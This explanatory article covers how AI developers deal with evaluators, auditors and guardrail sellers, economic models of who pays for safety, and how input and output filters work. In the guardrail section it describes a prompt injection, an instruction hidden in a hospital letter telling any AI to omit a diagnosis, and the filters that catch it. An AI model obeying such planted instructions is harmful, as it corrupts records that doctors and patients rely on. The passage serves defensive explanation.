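# Relations between AI developers and the providers of safety tools and audits

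## Who supplies AI safety tools and what they need from developers

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks, from writing software to summarising text. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, and many others build products on them. Other firms and non-profits work on safety by testing the models, selling filters for them, or checking whether the companies that train them keep their promises. These organisations depend on a model's developer for access, information and time, and the developer is mostly free to decide how much of each they get.

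The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluating organisations worldwide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ a few hundred people full-time to test the most advanced models.

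### The parties and their customers

Seven kinds of party take part, and one organisation can act as several of them.

| Party | What it does | Who pays it | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a general-purpose model and controls access to it | Integrators, deployers, individual users | – |
| Integrator | Builds a product on a developer's model, often with safety measures of its own | Deployers | A stable model, documentation, notice of changes |
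| Deployer | Puts an AI system to use in its own work or offers it to users | Its own clients | The model's known limits, usually by way of the integrator |
| Guardrail seller | Sells filters that check what goes into a model or comes out of it, and block or flag some of it | Integrators, deployers, developers | News of fresh attacks and of changes in what the model refuses |
| Supplier of test environments | Builds simulated settings, such as a mock company network, in which to watch a model act | Developers, evaluators | Early versions of the model, a clear account of the risk in question |
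| Evaluator | Tests models or safety measures and reports the findings | Developers, governments, donors | Access before release, computing power, enough days |
| Auditor | Checks a developer's conduct against a standard, a law or a commitment | Developers, donors; in some proposals insurers or a public fund | Internal records, interviews with staff |

Suppose a company buys access to a general-purpose model, writes instructions that turn four pages of doctors' notes into half a page, and sells the product to clinics. The company is the integrator and the clinic is the deployer. The company might also buy a guardrail that stops a summary from going out with another patient's name in it, and a careful clinic might ask for an evaluator's report before it signs. If the company also trained the model on clinical text, it would become a downstream developer, a term that *On Regulating Downstream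 AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses for anyone who modifies another firm's model.

The notes company and the developer have a vertical relation, meaning that they work at different stages of producing one product. OpenAI and Anthropic compete at the same stage, since either could sell the notes company its model. Rivals sometimes cooperate on safety, and Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. But neither needs the other's model to make its own product, whereas the notes company has nothing to sell without a developer's model. It can change developers, but it would then have to test its summaries again.

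In a vertical relation, both firms gain when clinics buy the summariser, so their interests largely align. They diverge over who does the safety work, because each firm may do less of it, expecting the other to do more (free-riding). Faults can also spread beyond these two firms. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) describes base models that companies repurpose for summarisation or transcription and then again for hiring, email or podcasts. Cen calls a firm that many others depend on in this way a choke point. A fault in one widely used model can therefore affect hundreds of products at once, and the makers of those products may not know that they share it.

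### What the developer knows and what the notes company knows

The developer knows what text went into the model, how the later stages of training shaped its answers, and which attacks still work on it. It also knows what it is about to change. For example, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, explains that OpenAI can make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A medical notes company whose client clinics treat rare infections could in principle encounter such refusals without having changed anything itself, and only OpenAI could tell it whether that would happen.

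Developers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues list this among evaluators' practical problems: developers may swap in a weaker or compressed version of a model when their servers are overloaded, or update the model in the middle of a test. An integrator using the same servers would not know about the changes either. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed its tests last month may behave differently today. Even an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input.

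The notes company knows things the developer could not learn from testing. It knows that the same abbreviation can mean different things at different hospitals. It also knows whether doctors reread the full note before prescribing or rely on the summary alone, so it can judge that leaving out a penicillin allergy is far worse than writing a clumsy sentence. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that developers are unlikely to have the sector knowledge to adapt a model to every use or foresee every risk from a modification, while the firms that modify it may miss the risks if they lack information about the underlying model.

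Confidentiality limits how much information developers and tool providers exchange. The notes company cannot share patient records freely. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a better reason to withhold details of a safeguard is that they help people who want to break it. Contracts also restrict disclosure. Cen's team, which is mapping the dealings between AI firms from public sources, keeps running into confidentiality clauses. It also finds that a company may describe the same dealing differently in a press release and in a filing to the financial regulator.

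### Upstream and downstream safety work

This split in knowledge corresponds to two traditions of safety work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for what developers do to the model itself, largely without regard to any particular use. They measure dangerous capabilities, attack the model to find its flaws, retrain it and add filters. "Downstream" safety is the older practice of engineers in aviation or medical devices, who start from a harm in a specific setting and work back to its causes. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while the most important control for the same robot in a factory may be a switch that disables it before maintenance staff come near.

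Downstream engineers have methods for finding such harms, such as the hazard and operability study, in which a team uses a list of guidewords to ask how each function of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. For the summariser, "omission" could mean a summary without the allergy, "commission" a diagnosis that no doctor made, "too much" a dose ten times too high, and "other than" a different patient's medication. A test of whether the model explains how to build a bomb would not detect any of these errors.

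McDermid and colleagues also compare failure rates. Safety-critical engineering may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while in tests of AI models, jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past a model's safety training) have succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts. They say that whether this makes the models unacceptable depends on the use, which seems right. In a clinic where only the doctors type into the summariser, a high jailbreak rate may matter little, but an omission rate of one in a thousand may matter a great deal.

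Certifying a model once for all uses would be convenient for a developer, but it would probably be hard. Car makers have tried analysing components separately from any vehicle, and McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult because an electric motor may sit on the rear axle, at each wheel or in some mixture of the two, and the analyst has to work through every arrangement. A language model has vastly more uses than a motor. Still, upstream work reaches further than downstream work, since one repair to the model improves every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. The notes company, for example, could test its summaries carefully and still depend on a model that it cannot inspect.

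### Checkpoints, early access and finished systems

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint from some weeks before launch is testing an earlier version of the model customers will use, and the two may behave differently. A series of checkpoints can also show when in training a behaviour appeared. OpenAI has promised assessors working inside the company materials including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

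Pre-release access lets outside parties use a model before it is generally available, so their findings can still change the product. Brundage and colleagues note that, in pre-release tests, the British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. Such access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before release.

What an evaluator can find also depends on how much access it has. With black-box access, it can send inputs and read outputs, and most evaluators had no more than that at the end of 2025. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Brundage and colleagues count access to logs, training data and internal documents as a separate kind, since these are outside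 the model.

All this concerns the model, but the clinic uses a finished system, which consists of the model, the notes company's instructions, the link to the patient record, any guardrail, and the screen on which a doctor reads the result. Good system design may limit the harm a weak model does, while a system with a strong model can still fail if the link fetches the wrong file. Guardrails need particular care because a filter that runs on the same underlying model as the summariser may miss the same errors. Engineers call this a common mode failure.

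System tests are closer to what the clinic cares about, but they are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, accordingly treats the context of use as something for evaluators to report. A test that imitates an ordinary user and one that imitates an attacker can give very different results for the same model, so a reader needs to know which test produced a figure.

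### Why an auditor differs from a tool seller

A guardrail seller has to satisfy its customer. If the filter blocks half of all summaries, or lets through names it should catch, the notes company will probably notice and can buy another. An auditor's finding is also meant for the clinic, its insurer, the patients and a regulator, who did not pay for it and cannot easily check it. They need an accurate finding, but whoever pays for the audit may prefer a mild one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

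Evaluators fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own industry body, gives three reasons to bring in outside assessors: to confirm safety claims, to make the methods more robust, and to add expertise. Expertise can help a developer even if it stays private, but confirmation is of little use unless outsiders can believe it, so an evaluator hired to confirm a claim takes on part of an auditor's duty to the public. Their tasks still differ. An evaluator might measure how often a model omits an allergy from a medical note, while an auditor would check whether the developer ran that test before every update, as it had said it would. Full audits of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, with deep access to a developer's records and practices, did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

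Some evaluators include a duty to outside readers in their terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, accepts money to cover the costs of some assessments and takes none for others. It states in each public report whether it received money for that assessment, and it refuses any funding that depends on the result.

### Five questions to ask of every case

Dealings between developers and outside safety firms vary a good deal in form, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

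1. When did the outside party get access? A warning that arrives after the launch cannot prevent harm at the launch, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.
2. Were its tools or tests adequate? Access proves nothing if the test could not have revealed the fault, as when a medical exam stands in for a check on dropped allergies.
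3. What could it see? An evaluator who reads only a model's answers has to take the developer's word for everything behind them.
4. Who paid? Whoever depends on a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the dependence need not be on cash: METR, an evaluator that says it takes no payment from AI companies, discloses that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it such a reason all the same.
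5. Who decided what was published? Outsiders can act only on the findings that reach them, and a developer with a veto could hold back the bad ones.

Developers and evaluators negotiate most contracts privately, case by case, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

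## Two economic models of who pays for safety

The notes company and its developer may each free-ride on the other's safety work. Two recent papers model mathematically how much such firms would spend on safety and what a safety rule would change. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a mild rule on the integrator alone can leave the product less safe than no rule at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such effect in a market where several integrators compete. The difference matters to lawmakers deciding whether a minimum safety standard should bind developers, integrators or both.

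Both papers start from assumptions about costs and revenues and derive what profit-seeking firms would do, without using data from real firms. Most of their disagreement seems to come from one assumption, about how the notes company reacts when the developer does less.

### A game between one developer and one integrator

Laufer and colleagues describe a game with four steps.

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the integrator, both or neither.
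2. The developer decides how much safety and how much performance to build into its model, or stays out of the market.
3. The integrator sees the model and adds safety and performance of its own, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, and the firms split it in a proportion they agreed beforehand.

The game represents safety and performance as a single number each. This is a drastic simplification, since a summariser might be good at refusing dangerous requests but bad at keeping allergies in its summaries. The integrator can raise both numbers but not lower them, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that in practice further training can weaken a model's safeguards. If either firm stays out, both earn nothing. Penalties are heavy enough that a firm that takes part always meets its safety floor.

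Each firm's cost grows with the square of what it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. Revenue grows in proportion to the product's final safety and performance. The developer receives a share δ (delta) of the revenue, and the integrator receives the rest.

The simplest example in the paper sets δ to one half, gives both firms the same costs, and assumes that work on safety neither helps nor hinders work on performance. Call the safety that the developer builds in *d* and the safety that the notes company adds *f*. Safety then contributes these amounts to the two firms' profits:

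- developer: (d + f)/2 − d²
- notes company: (d + f)/2 − f²

The notes company receives half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, however safe the model already was. Each increment of safety costs more than the last, so the company stops at f = 0.25, where the extra cost equals the extra revenue. The developer has the same revenue share and costs, so it stops at d = 0.25. The clinic gets a product with a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875 from safety. Each also earns 0.1875 from performance, which the table below leaves out because it is the same under every rule.

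### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose the regulator now requires the notes company to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.4. The product already reaches 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer cuts back. Before the rule, the notes company would have added 0.25 to whatever model it received, so a developer that did nothing would have shared the revenue from a product with a safety of 0.25 and earned 0.125. Under the rule, the notes company has to bring the product up to 0.4 by itself, so a developer that does nothing earns half of 0.4, or 0.2. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety.

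Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the notes company raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4. The company's costs rise from 0.0625 to 0.16, and its profit from safety falls to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring. The developer's behaviour is a form of free-riding.

The same formulas give the outcome under other rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Notes company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Notes company's profit |
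|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Final product at least 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| Base model at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Base model at least 0.5 and final product at least 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor below 0.375 on the notes company changes nothing, because the developer would lose money by cutting back on safety. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the floor backfires because the developer cuts back enough to leave the product less safe than it would have been without a floor. Above 0.5, the floor cannot backfire, because it requires a safer product than there would have been without it, but the notes company pays for the improvement. At 0.6, the company loses money on safety and stays in business only because it earns enough from performance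 to cover the loss. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this game.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Work on safety may even make work on performance more expensive, as long as the conflict is not so strong that a firm gives up one of the two. The floor in question lies just below the safety that the product would reach anyway. (The theorem as printed puts it just below the developer's own contribution, apparently by a slip, since the proof concerns the final level.)

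Without a rule, the developer chooses a level of safety work at which a slight cut would save as much as it lost in revenue. If a rule sets a safety floor of 0.49, the developer can cut its contribution by 0.02 while final safety falls by only 0.01, because the notes company has to make up the rest. The developer keeps the whole saving but loses only half as much revenue as it would have lost without the rule, so the cut is profitable.

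Bargaining does not always prevent this. The notes company could demand a larger share of the revenue in return for its extra work, but a revenue share does not oblige either firm to supply any particular amount of safety. Laufer and colleagues let the firms settle δ after they learn about the floors but before either invests. They try three methods, in which the firms maximise the sum of their profits, the product of their profits (the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics), or the smaller of the two profits. Across simulations of 49,686 games with different shares and floors, at least one combination of floors backfires under each method.

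Laufer argues by analogy in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that if the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. The analogy seems right only if restaurants cannot make careless suppliers bear the cost of the extra inspections, for instance by paying less for the ingredients. In the game, the notes company has no such option once it has seen the model, because the firms have already agreed on the split. Laufer also says that the paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and that its economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

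### Why floors on both firms can raise safety and profits

Each firm in the game pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both stop at 0.25. Each unit of safety earns the two firms a combined one unit of revenue, so their total profit would be highest if each provided 0.5. Final safety would then be 1, twice the unregulated level, and each firm's profit from safety would be 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

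They could promise each other to do this, but the notes company moves last. Once the developer has built in 0.5, the notes company still earns most by adding only 0.25. It then makes 0.3125, while the developer makes 0.125, less than if it had never tried. The developer can foresee this, so it does not try. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting.

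Two floors solve the problem. If the base model has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, the developer can invest knowing that the notes company will do its part. The rule works as a commitment device, something that makes a promise binding. Each firm gains 0.0625 from the rule and would be willing to pay up to that much for it. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that both firms' profits rise if both floors are slightly above what the firms would do anyway, provided that safety and performance do not interact too strongly in either direction. This is because each firm roughly breaks even on its own small increase and gains its share of the revenue from the other firm's increase.

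The regulator has to set the floors at the right levels, however, and in practice it would know much less about the two firms' costs than the model assumes. Floors that are too high drive the firms out of the market. It also matters which firm the floors apply to. A floor of 1 on the notes company alone would produce the same final safety as the pair of floors, but the developer would contribute only enough to keep the notes company in business, and the notes company's total profit would fall to zero.

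### Several integrators that compete

Tsoy models one developer and at least two downstream firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer booking questions. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Tsoy assumes that the developer bears none of these losses directly. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will then pay more for access to it.

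The developer moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each firm then bargains with the developer over an access fee, taking the other firms' fees as given. Next, each firm decides how much of its own safety data to add, and then how much to produce. Prices fall as total output rises, as in the Cournot model, a textbook account of competition between a few firms.

Safety enters through the cost of producing one unit:

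c = a + b/(n_eff)^β, where n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ

The symbols mean the following.

- *c* is the firm's cost per unit, including the average cost of accidents.
- *a* is what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model.
- *b* is the extra cost per unit when n_eff equals 1, that is, when nobody has collected any additional safety data.
- *n* is the number of data points the developer collects. The added 1 represents the safety the model had before the extra training.
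- *k* is the number of data points the firm collects for itself.
- *n_eff* is the effective number of data points, which counts the developer's data for less because they are less relevant to the firm's own task.
- *β* (beta) is any positive number and describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate.
- *ρ* (rho) lies strictly between 0 and 1 and describes how well the developer's data carry over to the firm's task.

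This example illustrates the formula with invented numbers, not Tsoy's. Both β and ρ are 0.5, which the model allows. If the developer collects 9,999 data points and a notes company collects none, n_eff is the square root of 10,000, which is 100, and the cost per unit is a + b/10. If the notes company adds 100 data points of its own, n_eff rises to 200 and the part of the cost that comes from imperfect training falls by about 29 per cent. To achieve the same improvement alone, the developer would need 30,000 more data points, raising n + 1 from 10,000 to 40,000.

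However, only the notes company benefits from the data it collects, whereas the developer's data benefit every firm. If every data point costs the same and we ignore strategy, extra training by the developer is cheaper only when more than 300 firms would otherwise collect 100 points each. Thirty firms that summarise doctors' notes would therefore spend less by collecting their own data, but an error that affects thousands of products would be cheaper for the developer to fix.

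The threshold depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the developer would need only about 280 more data points to give each firm another 100 effective ones, and three firms would be enough to make that worthwhile. Tsoy does not estimate ρ from data, but ρ probably varies considerably between problems. Training a model not to insult people should help in almost any product, while training it to keep drug doses intact in a summary will mostly help in medical ones.

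### Too much safety downstream and too little upstream

When firms act strategically, each has a target for n_eff, which is higher when accidents cost more and lower when data cost more. The firm collects only enough data to fill the gap between its target and what the developer has supplied. If the target is 200, the firm adds 100 when the developer's data are worth 100, 50 when they are worth 150, and nothing when they are worth more than 200. More work by the developer therefore saves the firms money, but it makes the products safer only once the developer's data exceed the firms' target.

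Tsoy finds that competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the combined profits of the developer and all the firms. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It counts all of that business as a gain, although much of it only moves from one firm to another.

Tsoy's formulas can be applied to five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones), with β still at 0.5. Their target is about 76 per cent higher than the one that would maximise total profit. It is still about 4.5 per cent below the level that is best for firms and customers together, even before counting the harm that accidents do to customers. Firms exceed that level only if there are many of them or their products are very similar.

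The developer, by contrast, does too little safety work to maximise the industry's profit, because the work makes every firm more profitable but the developer recovers only part of that gain through fees. If it can bargain for half of each firm's gain, the firms pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. This result holds as long as the firms still collect some data themselves. Fees per token, the unit of text by which developers usually bill, widen the shortfall because they raise the cost of each unit produced and so reduce use of the model.

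While the firms are still filling the gap, this shortfall makes safety more expensive but not worse. It lowers safety only after the firms have stopped collecting data, which happens when there are so many of them that the developer does all the work. Even then, lower safety is not certain, because competition between the firms also raises what they will pay for a safer model. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the developer *may* under-invest.

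The firms would collectively gain by paying the developer to do more. But each firm bargains alone, after the developer has collected its data, and a firm that paid for better training would also benefit its rivals. Tsoy suggests subsidizing the developer, which the regulator could finance partly by taxing the firms that benefit.

In this model, total safety tends to fall as the first few competitors enter the market and to rise again once there are many. As firms enter, each one earns less and lowers its own safety target, but the developer gains customers and has more reason to invest in safety.

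### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 180 on n_eff for firms whose target is already 200. In Tsoy's model, this floor has no effect. The firms would fill any gap up to 200 anyway, so a developer that cut back would gain nothing from the rule. A floor above 200 makes the firms do more, and the developer then does at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to two features of the earlier model: its quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and fee bargaining. The costs seem to matter more, because the result for weak floors follows from the firm's choice of data alone and would hold even with a single downstream firm. In Laufer and colleagues' game, each further unit of safety costs the notes company more than the last but brings in the same revenue, so the company adds a fixed amount of safety to any model. In Tsoy's model,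 each data point costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the firm aims for a fixed total. A weak floor can backfire only if it makes the notes company make up a safety shortfall that it would otherwise have left.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does less | The integrator adds the same amount as before | Integrators fill the gap up to their target |
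| Weak floor on integrators only | Can lower safety | Changes nothing |
| Stricter floor on integrators only | Raises safety, mostly at the integrator's expense | Raises safety unless the developer's work already exceeds the floor |
| Moderate floor on the developer only | Raises safety and lowers the developer's profit | Makes the developer pay more; safety rises only if the floor exceeds the integrators' target |

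Which assumption fits better probably depends on the safety work. If the notes company can buy labelled examples from a contractor at a fixed price, Tsoy's assumption looks closer to the truth. If it needs hospital doctors to check summaries, and the few who are willing have little time, costs will rise steeply and the assumption of Laufer and colleagues looks more plausible. Researchers could check whether integrators test more after a developer weakens a safeguard, but neither paper contains such evidence.

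A lawmaker who does not know which model applies could reasonably set safety floors for both integrators and developers. In Laufer and colleagues' game, well-chosen floors on both can benefit everyone. Tsoy analyses the two floors separately and finds that neither lowers safety. In both models, floors can also be too high, because integrators might stop using AI or the developer might leave the market.

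Tsoy extends the model to examine another option, making developers liable for accidents. If the regulator moves part of the existing liability from the integrators to the developer, safety and profits stay the same, because the developer raises its fees to match. Adding new liability increases safety when training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. When training cannot prevent them, the new costs mainly reduce profits, and the firms may then invest less.

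### Rival developers that release too early or wait for each other

Tsoy also considers several competing developers. As long as switching between them is costly for firms, competition lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. That analysis leaves out timing, which *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines.

Their model has two rival developers, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe, and two periods. In the first period, a developer can release its system, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the developer can then withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. Private tests (beta testing) give weaker evidence. A developer that releases first gains a larger share of the market, for example because it collects data from users and improves its system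 faster. An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, and its developer pays for only part of the damage. Choi and colleagues also assume that the two systems tend to have the same faults, because developers build them with similar methods.

Competition can lead developers to release too early even if private tests are perfect. In that case, nobody would learn anything more from an early release, and Choi and colleagues assume that releasing an untested system loses money on average in the first period. The two developers would therefore earn the most in total by waiting. They may still release early because each wants the advantage of being first, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Being first is most valuable when the rival's system is also safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would drop out anyway. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so similarity makes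 a race more likely.

If private tests are poor and the two systems have exactly the same faults, a developer can learn all it needs by watching what happens to its rival's system. Both may hold back, or only one may release, even when they would earn more in total if both released at once. This is also free-riding, but the developer is avoiding the risk of an experiment rather than the cost of safety work, as the notes company's supplier did.

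Between these extremes, the problem depends on the level of risk. When an unsafe system is fairly unlikely, the developers race. At higher risk, they wait for each other too long. At very high risk, nobody releases in the first period, which also maximises their joint profit. In some races, each developer would wait if it were sure that the other would, but it releases because it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues call these cases FOMO-driven, after the "fear of missing out". More precise tests can either increase or reduce the danger of a race.

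Choi and colleagues also derive a rule for liability. A single developer will choose the right time to release if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefit. For example, if a system earns its developer 10 million dollars and is worth another 20 million to customers, the developer receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of the damage in an accident. This rule is not enough when two developers compete, because each still gains by releasing first. They conclude that governments may have to regulate early releases directly, based on a risk assessment.

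Choi and colleagues' economic model assumes that a developer can take back an unsafe system, but this fails for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Fast Company Middle East mentions a recent example, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Copies of such a model stay in circulation whatever its developer later discovers, so a premature release would be worse than the economic model implies.

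### Catastrophes, auditors and tool sellers

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This restriction is reasonable for errors such as wrong advice about bookings or clumsy medical summaries, but it would be a mistake to apply the results to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A single attack could cost far more than any integrator could pay, and most of the victims would not be customers of the firms involved. A model of competing developers by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes, does cover existential risk.

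Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that no firm can use its access to the model to drive the others out of business. The second assumption may fail in fast-moving markets, where a firm that adopts AI early could push out its competitors.

Neither supply-chain model includes an auditor as a separate party. Laufer and colleagues assume that firms comply, and Tsoy assumes that the regulator can run a suitable audit at a fixed administrative cost and back it with large enough fines. Real audits can miss things, so a firm might pass one without reaching the floor.

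In both economic models, the integrators also know exactly how safe the developer's AI model is before they decide what to add. A real notes company usually doesn't, since the developer may change the model without telling it. This especially weakens Tsoy's reassuring result, because a firm cannot fill a gap it does not know about. If the developer quietly cut its safety work from 100 effective data points to 50, a notes company that still assumed 100 would sell a product 50 points below its target. An independent evaluator who discovered and reported the change could get the missing 50 points restored, so information from outside parties could be very useful even if they never improved a model themselves.

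Both models also leave out sellers of safety tools. One way to add them to Tsoy's is to treat a guardrail as a cheaper substitute for the firm's own data. If the guardrail halves the cost of each effective data point, with β and ρ at 0.5 as before, the firms' target rises by about 59 per cent. As long as the firms still do some of the work themselves, the developer cuts its own data collection to a quarter of its previous level, because the firms will pay less for its help. The products become safer overall, but more of their safety depends on the guardrail. The calculation assumes that the guardrail works as well as the data it replaces, and that its seller passes the whole saving on to the notes company.

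## Guardrail products that deployers add to a developer's model

A guardrail can replace some of an integrator's own safety work only if it blocks most harmful text and lets nearly all harmless text through. The notes company can buy a guardrail, download a free one, or use one the developer supplies with the model. In every case it still depends on the developer, because the guardrail has to suit a model that the developer can change or withdraw.

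### How a request passes through the filters

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's record into the summariser, and the record includes a letter from another hospital. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the letter for any AI system to leave out one diagnosis. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model should process but not obey. In a typical set-up, the request goes through four stages.

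1. An input filter checks the record for planted instructions and forbidden requests. It can block the request, cut out the suspicious passage, or pass everything on with a warning.
2. The model writes the summary. Its safety training may lead it to ignore the planted line even if the input filter missed it.
3. An output filter checks the summary before it reaches the doctor, for instance for another patient's name.
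4. A log stores the text, the filters' scores and the action taken, so that staff can investigate complaints and adjust the filters.

Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier typically scores each text, and the company chooses the threshold above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also stops more harmless text, so the same product can have very different error rates at two clinics that choose different thresholds.

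Filters take time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company limits both in its own filters. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier picks out text that might be relevant, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner examines only that text. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI sometimes gives the user an answer while the check is still running and intervenes later if necessary. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but if the notes company did the same, a doctor could read another patient's name before the filter removed it.

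### Filters from developers, open-weight classifiers and independent sellers

OpenAI offers deployers a ready-made filter, the Moderation API. People build this kind of classifier by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then training a model to tell them apart. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the policy is not part of its input, so changing the rules requires retraining.

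Open-weight classifiers are models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 under a licence that allows free commercial use. An integrator writes its own policy in ordinary language and submits it with the text to be classified. The notes company could write that a summary is unsafe if it omits an allergy mentioned in the record, and then submit the record and the summary together. The classifier returns a verdict and its reasoning, so the company can see why it flagged a summary and reword the policy the same day.

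OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which may also be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. The model handles only text, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. Meta's Llama Guard 4 can also check images, which would matter if the hospital letter were a scan. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier with 12 billion parameters that labels prompts and responses safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm it finds.

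Independent companies sell filters as a service. One of the best known is Lakera Guard. *Gate AI* (2026), a rival seller's report on its own product, calls it the most-cited commercial competitor in the field. A seller can spread the cost of keeping up with new attacks over many customers, whereas a small notes company could hardly bear that cost alone.

| Source | Who sets the policy | Where the text goes | Who can change or withdraw the filter |
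|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | To the developer | The developer |
| Open-weight classifier | The integrator, if the classifier accepts written policies | It can stay on the integrator's computers | Nobody else, once the integrator has a copy |
| Independent seller | The seller, often with options for the customer | Often to the seller | The seller |

Some independent sellers build their guardrail products on AI developers' models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, compared guards built on different open-weight models. Guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma models, and within one family larger guards did better. A seller that adapts another company's model is itself a downstream developer, and the quality of its product depends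 partly on the original model.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the summariser handles a million requests, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
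| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are correct, or 8.7 per cent. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate among harmless requests from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

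Whether 8.7 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the summariser asks the doctor to remove the letter and try again, false alerts are a small nuisance affecting one harmless request in a hundred. If an employee spends two minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts from the million requests takes 365 hours. Suspending every user who triggers an alert would be indefensible, because more than ten harmless requests would lead to a suspension for each harmful one.

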